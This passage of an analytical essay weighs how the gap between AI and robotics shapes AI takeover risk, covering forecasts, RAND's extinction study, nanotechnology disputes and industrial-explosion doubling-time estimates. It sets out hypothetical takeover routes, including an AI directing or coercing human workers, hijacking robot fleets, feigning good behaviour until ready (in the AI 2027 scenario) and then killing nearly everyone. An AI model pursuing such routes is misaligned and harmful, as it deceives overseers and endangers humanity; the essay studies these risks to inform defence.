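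Companies' forecasts deserve particular caution because they can serve a commercial interest. Hassabis's 18-month forecast for physical intelligence and Altman's hopes for a humanoid in 2027 could both help their companies attract investors, customers and staff. But a commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only limited weight to AI company researchers who expected automated AI research sooner than they did. Seven months later, they moved their own dates much closer. Independent forecasters can have motives too. For example, Lifland and colleagues used their November post to call for an industry-wide pause.

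The record of past forecasts is a reason to doubt any date for robots that depends only on how good the latest demonstration looks. It doesn't show that people always expect robots too early and AI too late. The early dates in *AI 2027* looked too optimistic for a year and then became plausible again, and people remember spectacular failures better than forecasts that came true.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

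Cotra and Lee each named things to watch over the next two or three years. Several of them had already changed by late 2026.

| What to watch | Named by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot skills | Both | Clear progress, but still slow and unreliable |
| Robot hands | Cotra | Better movement and touch, with little evidence on durability |
| Number of humanoids | Both | Nearly four times as many shipped as a year earlier, by one count |
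| Cost and repair | Lee | Prices falling quickly, but little public evidence about repairs |
| Humanoids taking over a growing share of jobs | Lee | Factories still install far more conventional robots |
| Automation of AI's supply chain | Cotra | Unclear without the detailed survey she wants |

General-purpose robotics is still progressing, as Figure's home trials and Astra's results with robot arms show. Cotra would have expected robots later if progress had stalled.

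Robocurve's experiments also support Lee's belief that robots' "brains" have held them back more than their bodies. Using the same pair of arms, the strongest general models stacked bowls far more reliably than the weakest, so better software must explain the difference. But every model failed to stand bottles upright, partly because the arms had limited reach. Stacking bowls is also very different from the repair work that Lee has in mind.

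The nearly fourfold rise in humanoid shipments is the kind of evidence Lee said would count against his forecast. But shipments started from a very small number, and according to Counterpoint's figures, few of the robots went to factories or warehouses. The rise should change Lee's forecast a little, but a similar rise in robots doing ordinary paid work would be much stronger evidence.

His concern about repairs is harder to check because manufacturers publish how many cycles a part should last, but not how often their robots break down or how many hours mechanics spend on them. Those figures would be a better test of his forecast than more demonstration videos.

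Cotra most wants a map of everything AI systems need, from mines and power stations to chip factories, with a count of the people each step still requires. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If her forecast is right, that number should fall noticeably within a few years, whether or not the machines replacing them are humanoid. She also expects a period when nobody can be sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people will still do a few jobs and it won't be obvious whether anything could replace them.

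## How much physical capacity a takeover would need

Lee expects it to take decades to build robots that can replace people, while Kokotajlo expects AI to surpass the best human researchers within a few years. If both are right, extremely capable AI will have few machines of its own for a long time. Some aims would be easier for an AI to achieve during that time than others, because swinging an election takes far less equipment than outliving humanity.

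| The AI's aim | Physical capacity it would need | Could people provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence events | Computers that somebody else runs, with an internet connection | Yes, often without knowing it |
| Hold power against resistance | Computers that opponents can't switch off, and enough force to deter or defeat them | Yes, if enough of them cooperate |
| Survive without people | Machines that maintain power supplies, computers and one another | Only in advance |
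| Expand without people | All of that, plus mines, chip factories and robot factories that run without workers | Only in advance |

A takeover requires lasting control, so an AI would have to hold power against resistance. But it could do so while still relying on people to mine copper and repair power stations.

### Influencing events

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a powerful AI that has no body but can use a computer to direct people, order materials, and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Such an AI could use any machine it could reach over a network and any person willing to work for it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is trying to build this kind of AI.

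Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, think that lacking a body would hardly limit an AI. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the book's website, they write that it could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask them for help. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison in similar ways.

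They also give examples from existing AI. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had made up. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. These cases show that people will act on what an AI writes and can become attached to it. But going to a parade only takes an evening, so it is weak evidence that people would break the law or risk their lives for an AI.

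When Lee wrote about AI takeover in Understanding AI, his readers suggested more ordinary routes. One pointed out that anybody with a remote job can earn money and use it to hire people in other cities without going there. Another said that warehouse workers already pack whatever the software lists, and drivers go where a navigation app sends them. An AI that controlled such software could direct large numbers of people without needing any of them to conspire with it.

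Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams to taking over the world. The reader answered that an AI might only want to influence human affairs to its own advantage. That could do serious harm, but it isn't a takeover if people can still discover the interference and shut the AI down.

### Holding power against resistance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could survive such an attempt and win the conflict that followed. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he attributes their advantage to their number, assuming that they have no bodies and are no more intelligent than skilled people.

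His calculation starts from the fact that it takes far more computation to train a model than to run it. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

or about 320 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

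The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If developers could train the same AI with a ten-thousandth of the computation, the calculation would give only 32,000 copies. Developers could run more copies on other computers, but the AIs would not automatically start out as numerous as a large country's workforce.

Karnofsky also assumes that all the AIs work together against humanity. If some stayed loyal, people could use them to find and stop the others. He accepts that competing companies and governments might normally keep one another in check, but he thinks this would fail if their AIs had more in common with each other than with their owners.

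Because people could still attack the data centres, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might own it on paper, or a government might agree to protect it. The AIs might also keep using a company's servers while its staff believed the work was ordinary. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

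Lee could not accept one step of this argument, that the AIs would develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, it would have to build ports and airports first. Small workshops scattered around the world could make light weapons, but Lee thinks a global war also requires heavy equipment, which has to be made at larger sites.

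Lee makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas, which people sometimes cite as a case of a more advanced group defeating a less advanced one. The Europeans brought guns that industries at home had already made. If they had arrived with no modern tools, he says, they would have needed decades to make a gun.

This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could secretly build an army from nothing. It is weaker if the AI gains influence over a government that already has an army, since a defence ministry doesn't need a permit. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes control of one country this way and rules through human figureheads. Dictators rely on soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and an AI that these people obeyed would not need robots. But they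 could also turn against the AI, as they have turned against many human rulers.

Karnofsky thinks that people would give AIs most of the physical capacity they needed for a takeover. Companies would put AIs in charge of vehicles, robots and business decisions because it was profitable, and armed forces might let them operate drones. Lee agrees that humanity would be in trouble if it put AI in charge of everything and the AI turned hostile. He concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether people will have the discipline to do this.

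### Taking over machines that already exist

An AI might also take control of machines without permission. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, an American organisation that studies security policy, warn that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. They count self-driving cars, drones and household robots as well as humanoids, and worry most about machines that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run capable AI.

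Yudkowsky and Soares add that the longer AI takes to become intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to take over. They expect that it could do so by hacking or deceiving people, if companies had not already given it control of them.

For now, few machines that such an AI could control can do varied physical work. Most industrial robots are arms that stay at their workstations, and few humanoids do regular work yet. Cars and drones are far more numerous, but they can't do jobs like repairing an electrical transformer.

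A stolen fleet would also be hard to keep running. Humanoids need recharging every few hours, and their owners could cut off the power to the chargers. Robots seized by surprise might do enormous damage in a day, but they could help the AI hold power for years only if people or other machines maintained them.

### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer also led a RAND project on whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

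The team found that causing human extinction would take much more than causing a catastrophe. They thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team still judged engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction. Greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without being stopped.

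The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support

The last condition matters because society would collapse before everyone died. The AI would then have to keep looking for survivors with nobody running the power stations.

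Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause extinction, so the study did not confirm its starting hypothesis. The study also can't rule out methods that the team did not consider. A superhuman AI might find some, but this possibility alone doesn't indicate how likely that is.

Critics of the RAND study replied that its conditions don't all have to hold at the start, because an AI could take control first and acquire the machines later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country. The Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly 1,150, or about one person in 8,000. On this view, an AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to have people build whatever it needed.

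The reply is right that controlling people takes far fewer deaths than eliminating them. But the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could have bombed their other cities next. Their surrender shows that a conqueror may have to kill few people, but it is much weaker evidence that a conqueror needs little equipment. It also doesn't show whether an AI could keep control during the years it spent building, since an occupied population can sabotage the factories.

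According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, an AI could kill everyone without robots if it did not mind being destroyed as well. It could also rule over living people without robots. Only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need machines that worked independently of them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also argues that murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI that depends on the present economy. People run the power plants and make the replacement parts that such an AI needs. This should deter an AI that wants to survive and understands its situation, but not one that is indifferent to its own survival or wrongly believes its robots could do this work.

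Some writers doubt that an AI would want to remove people. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* notes that huge numbers of people already work on building data centres, expanding the power supply and mining the materials that AI needs. A superintelligence could let them continue, but this would give it a reason to keep people alive only for as long as it needed their labour.

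People might also die even if the AI doesn't set out to kill everyone. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, lists several ways this could happen. Killing many people might help AIs win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Later, the AIs' industrial growth might make the planet unliveable. That last danger requires an industrial economy that can continue without human workers.

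### Surviving without people

This is what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. Her test in Planned Obsolescence is whether the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a milestone that people could picture more easily than AGI.

Her definition includes growth, but mere survival would be easier. The AI would have to keep a power supply working, protect its buildings and replace whatever broke. It could postpone making new chips for a long time. Suppose that a tenth of its chips failed each year. If the AI could keep its most important functions running on a tenth of the original number, the time before it needed new ones would be

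*t* = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 22 years

It might also salvage chips from computers people had left behind. Cotra suggests that the AIs could also fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient.

Power is a more urgent problem. The electricity grid has many parts that wear out, and nobody knows exactly how long it would run unattended. A small AI population might not need the grid. Solar panels could supply a few data centres, but many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails. A robot would have to rewire them. Hydroelectric plants might also keep running for weeks or months.

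The robots could be the weakest part of the system. With constant use, the tendons in their hands might wear out within months, long before most of the chips failed. Robots would therefore have to repair one another, using spare parts that people had made earlier or parts from an automated factory. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile many parts while people were still working. This would give it more time, but it would be self-sufficient only if it could start making parts before the stockpile ran out.

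How long AI could survive therefore depends on the scale of what it has to keep running. A few data centres with solar panels, spare chips and a workshop of robots might last for years, but today's AI industry probably would not last nearly as long because it needs so much power.

### How many people an AI would still need

An AI could become self-sufficient gradually, needing fewer people each year, so Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems still depend on. She guesses the number is tens of millions today. She also frames this as how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

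Nobody has made the detailed count that would test her guess, and deciding whom to include would be difficult. Collier told Cotra and Lee that it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs chemical suppliers, and they need lorry drivers. All these workers need food and medical care, and counting the people who provide them would make the total much larger.

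Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population might get by with a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. Lee thought AIs might be able to use people this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he said, the AIs could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

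Cotra then explained that she meant thousands of people in addition to millions of robots. The robots would do nearly all the work, and people would do the awkward tasks that remained, as they do in highly automated factories. Lee still disagreed, because someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, and these jobs are spread all over the world. He was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

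A rough calculation shows why location matters so much to his argument. Suppose an AI economy had 50,000 mines, power stations and factories, and each needed one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each post would take about four people working 40 hours each. The economy would need more than 200,000 workers, even if they spent nearly all their time waiting for something to go wrong.

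If a site could wait a day or two for help, a travelling crew of four might look after 20 sites. The same economy would then need only 10,000 people. An AI could also close remote sites and make fewer kinds of products, since it would have no use for most of what people buy. Cotra's "thousands" therefore looks possible for an economy designed to need little human help. Lee's much larger figure is more plausible for today's economy.

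The number matters because it determines how much cooperation the AI must obtain. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the shares are as follows:

| People the AI needs | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 410 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |

If one person in 100,000 were willing to help an AI against the rest of humanity, the AI would have about 82,000 helpers. That is too few to replace a workforce of 20 million, but enough to fill 10,000 jobs several times over. A smaller workforce would also be easier to coerce, because guarding a thousand prisoners is far easier than guarding millions. Cotra says that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of any takeover scenario.

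The workers' skills could matter as much as their number. If the AI knew everything about the work, almost any healthy adult could follow its instructions, and it could replace anyone who refused. But if it still needed engineers who understood a particular machine, a few hundred of them could stop it by refusing to work. If the workforce were very small, the AI's opponents could also try to hide or evacuate the people it depended on.

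AI's dependence on millions of workers protects humanity only if those workers can act together. Most of them keep the AI running because it is their job, and they may not know what it is doing with the power they supply. They would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and they might lose their own electricity and wages by doing so.

The measure could also help people notice a takeover attempt. Cotra points out that a present-day AI trying to take over would have to work towards becoming more self-sufficient, perhaps by manipulating people into building what it needed, and that people could watch for signs of this.

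### Expanding without people

To grow, an AI population would need the whole chain of production. In Cotra's example, robots would mine very pure quartz, and other machines would turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power stations the chips need. The AIs would also have to find substitutes as the best deposits ran out, deal with the heat and pollution from their industry, and prepare for rare events such as solar storms.

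A gap anywhere in this chain could stop the growth. A company can hire people for the few percent of industrial work that Binder thinks machines couldn't do today, but an AI without people would have to redesign the process or do without the product.

The essay on robotic infrastructure tries to describe how an AI might get that far with ordinary technology. After gaining control of a country, it would use robots to build more robots until its economy was about as large as the rest of the world's. The essay names chip factories as the main difficulty and gives a rough guess of around a year for the whole process.

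That guess is hard to reconcile with what Denain and Rivière found about manufacturing. Even with unlimited money, a robot factory takes at least six months to build. An economy as large as the rest of the world's would need many of them, along with mines and power stations. Superhuman planning might shorten the schedule, but a year allows barely one round of factory building.

Other countries could also attack the AI before it was ready. Satellites can detect a new mine or power station, and the essay accepts that such an economy would be difficult to hide. An AI that already held power worldwide would not have this problem and could spend decades on construction. Expansion is therefore much harder for an AI that needs it to win a conflict than for one that has already won.

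### Nanotechnology as a disputed shortcut

Some AI researchers think a superintelligence could avoid nearly all of this by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. If such machines could build larger ones, an AI might need only a laboratory to start with. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, this idea appears so often in extinction scenarios because ordinary factories are visible, slow to build and dependent on people, while nanotechnology might be none of these.

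In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double in number in less than a day. Every living cell also contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. These examples show that self-copying machines are possible, as are tiny factories that can make many different products.

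They argue that an intelligent designer could do better than evolution, which can only make small changes that are each useful. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat, for instance, runs all the way down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up again. A direct route would be much shorter, but evolution would have had to make several changes at once to create it. Proteins are also weak, because most of the forces that hold them in shape are far weaker than the bonds in diamond.

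In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler worked out designs for stronger machines that would assemble products by moving molecules into exact positions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler's cautious calculations allow for factories that double in number every hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think inventing such machines is mainly an intellectual problem, which a superintelligence could solve without very long testing.

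Scientists have disputed Drexler's ideas for decades. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* names the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among his critics. Drexler answers that they misunderstood him and that he never proposed a device that could make every possible object. *Drexler Smalley Debate* records his argument with Smalley over whether machines that position individual molecules are physically possible.

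Attempts to build such nanobots have gone badly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written in 2023 by a computational physicist, follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. The project planned to assemble objects from diamond-like materials and hoped to complete three of its four stages by 2023. The physicist found no sign that it had placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

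The basic task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a tiny tool, set them on the surface and pull the tool away. At that scale the tool holds the atoms with a chemical bond, so it can't just let go. The physicist compares this to a bricklayer who has to glue a hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall and then tear the hand free. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools left the atoms on the surface only one time in five. In a later simulation the tool worked every time, but the physicist was not convinced.

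Only one experimental team joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the researchers could not have checked whether they had succeeded. They switched to silicon and operated a mechanical switch on its surface. The physicist guesses that at the pace of research in 2023, Drexler's kind of factory would take at least 60 years, if it ever worked.

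AI could increase that pace. The physicist answers that accurate simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and that somebody still has to prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why an experiment failed. An AI could build automated laboratories, but that would itself be a large physical project, and the AI would have to finish it without nanotechnology.

Commenters objected that this forecast covers only the next decade or so and assumes there won't be the sudden leap in AI's abilities that Yudkowsky expects. Some also thought the focus on diamond was too narrow, since an AI might begin by redesigning living cells. The failed experiments are good evidence that one route is hard for people, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do by another route. They still count against the claim that the problem can be solved mainly by thinking, because the project's calculations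 had not shown how hard it would be to see the surface.

Cotra and Lee disagree about this too. Lee points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Human hands, which heal themselves, may have a similar advantage over anything made of steel and plastic. He therefore thinks matching them could require a different kind of technology, which might take decades to develop. Cotra thinks the same kind of technology might remove the need for robots. She imagines AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in the laboratory research needed to develop it. She doesn't think anyone can show that this is very unlikely.

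Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would likely find something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they say their argument doesn't depend on it, and the takeover scenario in their book leaves it out. A reader who rejects nanotechnology can still accept that an AI might gain power through people and existing machines, but will find it much harder to believe that the AI could do without those people soon afterwards.

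## How a gap between AI and robotics changes the risk

An AI that depends on millions of people is in a weaker position than one with millions of robots. How long that weakness lasts depends largely on which technology matures first. Four simplified cases cover most of the possibilities:

| Case | What a hostile AI could do | What people could refuse to do | Likely warning | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
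| AI far ahead of robotics | Hack computers, and pay, persuade or direct people | Nearly all physical work | Little before the AI becomes dangerous, more before it can manage without people | AI companies and the countries that host them |
| Both advance together | The same, with more machines each year | Less each year | Accidents and lost jobs, but no obvious turning point | Countries with both AI and factories |
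| Robots widespread before very capable AI | Take over a large robot workforce soon after arriving | Little, if robots already do most of the work | Years of experience with weaker systems, then very little | Robot makers and whoever controls their software |
| Both slow | Little at first | Nearly everything for decades | The most | Nobody quickly |

### Does needing people protect them?

In late 2026, the world was closest to the case where AI is far ahead of robotics. A hostile AI would then still need people to build and repair things. This could protect humanity, because the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and people could stop working.

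The AI would have reason to keep alive only the people it depends on. If 20 million workers could sustain it, it would need them and the people who feed and treat them, but not most of the other eight billion. It would also have no reason to let the workers make decisions. Slaveholders' dependence on the people they enslaved kept many of those people alive but did not make them free.

Stopping work could be a stronger protection, because an AI needs many kinds of workers at once. Suppose it depends on ten groups, such as power-station operators and chip engineers, and can't replace any of them. If each group independently has an 80% chance of continuing to work, the chance that all ten continue is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So an AI could lose work it depends on even if most people were willing to serve it.

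That calculation fails if the AI can replace the people who refuse. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a superintelligence could hire people who know nothing about construction, watch them through their phones and tell them where each part goes. The workers might not know what the building was for.

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee said he didn't think people would put up with a society in which an AI directed them this way, and he hoped they wouldn't. In *AI 2027*, however, many people who have lost their jobs to AI willingly work under the AI's direction in new industrial zones, for huge salaries and a share of the profits. The AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The American and Chinese governments both support the zones because each fears falling behind the other.

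This weakens Lee's earlier argument that workers would realise they were building an AI's weapons and report it. In the scenario, everybody knows about the factories and many people know about the weapons. But they don't know that the AI has aims of its own, so they see no reason to refuse.

In *AI 2027*, dependence on people restrains the AI for a while. In December 2027 it could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in notes to the scenario that it prioritizes reliability over speed, and that humans still have nuclear weapons and greater physical capabilities. It waits until mid-2030, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

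People therefore get two and a half more years, but they use that time to build the robots that will let the AI do without them. Each week without incident also increases their trust in the AI, which behaves well only because it is not yet ready to take over. The story shows how an AI's dependence on people could delay a takeover without preventing it, but it is not evidence about what real AIs would do.

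People would also get less warning in this case than the slow pace of construction suggests. If AI companies automate their own research first, as Kokotajlo expects, the outside world might look almost normal when superintelligence arrives. In the scenario, people probably lose their last chance to stay in control before the first robot zones open. New mines and robot factories would be easy to see, but by then the AI might already be advising the officials who decide whether to stop them.

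AI companies and their governments would gain the most power at first. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top AIs, so that about ten minds make almost every important decision. But as long as robots are scarce, countries that make chips, magnets and machinery can still withhold those goods. A country with excellent AI and few factories would need those countries' cooperation almost as much as the AI would.

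### The industrial explosion

How long people keep this leverage depends on how quickly AI could build a workforce of machines. Forethought calls this process an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Cameras and microphones let an AI watch people work and advise them, while other AIs reorganise companies. Forethought estimates that better individual work could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

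This estimate is probably too high. Top companies are more productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two gains overlap. The researchers made some allowance for equipment, which AI can't improve quickly without robots. But a factory also needs roughly ten times the materials, such as steel, to produce ten times the output, and advice to its workers doesn't supply them. Even a much smaller gain would matter for takeover risk, because this stage needs no new robots.

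In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. The system as a whole can reproduce itself, though no single robot has to. One factory might make motors, another the tools for the motor factory, and so on. As the number of machines grows, they can build new ones faster, so growth no longer depends on the number of human workers.

The third stage is nanotechnology, because small machines could reproduce faster than large ones. Forethought uses animals to guess the maximum rate at which machines complex enough to rebuild an economy could reproduce. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. But animals grow from food they find around them, while robots need refined metals and computer chips.

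The researchers expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI starts speeding up its own development, and to proceed more slowly, because building factories takes longer than copying software.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Forethought uses two methods to estimate the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of robots and similar machines to double. Both assume that AI already controls robots well but that physical technology is no better than today's.

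The first method compares the value of American manufacturers' buildings and equipment with the value those manufacturers add each year:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions. NIST, the US standards agency, says manufacturing contributed $2.3 trillion to the economy in 2022, measured in 2012 prices. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out in the division.

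The two-year estimate is only a starting point. The actual time could be longer, because factories take time to build and the calculation ignores wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing equipment. Running automated factories day and night could shorten it. The researchers then guess that AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The division also ignores compounding, because it treats new machines as idle until the whole stock has doubled. If every new machine started work immediately, the time would be

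ln 2 ÷ (2.6 ÷ 5.4) ≈ 1.4 years

Wear would instead lengthen the doubling time, to about 1.7 years if 8% of the equipment wore out each year. A bigger problem is that the $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturing. Factories also need mines, railways and power stations, which have to grow with them. And much manufacturing produces food, medicine and other goods that can't be turned into more factories.

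The second method gave a payback time of five months for a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the average pace, and so does $240,000 of work a year. That price assumes the robot maker can use existing factories. Once those are full, someone has to build new ones. Companies normally spread a factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double within a year, they would have to recover that cost in one year, so the factory's share of each robot's price would be ten times higher. Building factories in weeks would be even more expensive, if it were possible at all. This is why Forethought does not rely on the five-month figure.

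The payback time is very sensitive to the robot's price and speed. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while Western companies' pilot robots cost $90,000 to $100,000 to produce. Today's robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, not twice as fast. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives:

| Robot's pace, working day and night | Value of work per year | Payback at $100,000 | Payback at $35,000 |
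|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average worker's | $240,000 | 5 months | Under 2 months |
| Same as the average worker's | $120,000 | 10 months | 3.5 months |
| One-third | $40,000 | 2.5 years | 10.5 months |
| One-tenth | $12,000 | 8.3 years | 2.9 years |

A $100,000 robot that works at a tenth of human pace and lasts three years would wear out long before it paid for itself. The table also leaves out repairs and the cost of the AI. Even the cheapest general model in Robocurve's tests, at just under $6 an hour, would cost about $50,000 a year to run continuously, which is more than a robot working at a third of human pace would earn.

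A more fundamental problem with using wages is that a robot can earn $240,000 a year only while human labour is expensive. If there were hundreds of millions of robots, the price of manual work would fall, and each robot would take longer to pay for itself. So although the calculation explains why investors would rush to buy the first capable robots, it is a poor guide to how quickly an economy could reproduce itself. Forethought also puts less weight on it than on the first method.

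### A test with the whole economy

Binder's input-output model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* avoids several of these problems because it includes the suppliers. It covers 398 industries and assumes a $30,000 robot that does about $260,000 of work a year. In the model, the robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy still takes about a year to double because buildings, machinery and power stations take longer to produce enough output to replace themselves.

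This also explains why his result doesn't change much when robots cost more. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, and factories run their present hours, the economy doubles in just over two years. The doubling time is also around two years if people consume a moderate share of the output instead of reinvesting everything.

Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. An economy that doubles every ten months would more than double while a factory took two years to build, and the materials in the unfinished factory would produce nothing in the meantime. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. On average, materials would then sit idle for only half that time, because builders don't need everything on the first day.

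A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that chip production could become the bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and have long lead times, and more spending may not speed them up much. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so industry could compensate by building more chip factories at once. He conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his model could miss a bottleneck inside a broader industry. This gap in the analysis is important because neither the robots nor the AI can work without chips.

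*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from any year since 1947, output could double in four to eight months. All these results assume an economy with the right mix of industries, and Binder finds that today's economy would need several years to reach that mix. So even on assumptions that favour fast growth, a superhuman AI that arrived before capable robots would need people for years.

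### Would growth keep accelerating?

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as robots become easier to make. From the history of other industries, the researchers estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the doubling time halves after every *k* doublings, the total time can never exceed

*kT* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*kT*

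If the first doubling takes one year and *k* is three, the limit is six years. It is two years if *k* is one and ten years if *k* is five. Growth would have to hit some other constraint before then, which the researchers think would be energy. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used as little energy as a human body.

Going from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion takes about 30 doublings. By the formula, that would take just under six years, and the last few doublings would take less than a day each. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, since no industry has followed such a curve for 30 doublings in a few years, and concrete takes time to harden. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment that improves more slowly could hold back everything else.

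### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The robot economy in *AI 2027* grows about as fast as these estimates suggest. By the end of 2028, the industrial zones produce a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in size in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this trade matters most at the beginning, when the zones rely on human mines for materials and can strip old equipment for parts.

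They support the one-year figure with an estimate based on Tesla's factory in Shanghai. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tons. They estimate the factory's own weight by taking the weight of the Empire State Building, 365,000 tons, and scaling it up by floor area. This gives about 590,000 tons, so the factory would produce its own weight in cars in roughly five months.

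But the factory doesn't make cars from raw materials. Steelworks, battery plants and hundreds of other suppliers produce much of what goes into each car, and the comparison leaves out the weight of their plants. A car factory also can't make another car factory. The arithmetic shows only that industry can process a lot of material quickly.

The scenario's production figures are also very optimistic. Output reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after the rapid build-up begins. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year was plausible three years after a surge in demand. A superintelligence might well expand production faster than human managers could, but it would have to build the gearbox factories before it could build the robots.

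### Who would want so much growth?

A commenter on Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day. If people stay in control, they might not want an economy that doubles every few months. Another commenter replied that rival leaders could spend the output on an arms race, which has no natural limit.

In the interview with Moorhouse, Binder also argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. Suppose two countries have equal industries that can double every year, but one starts growing two years earlier. It will have four times as much industry as the other while both keep growing. At the recent pace for robots, one doubling every six years, the same head start would give it only 26% more.

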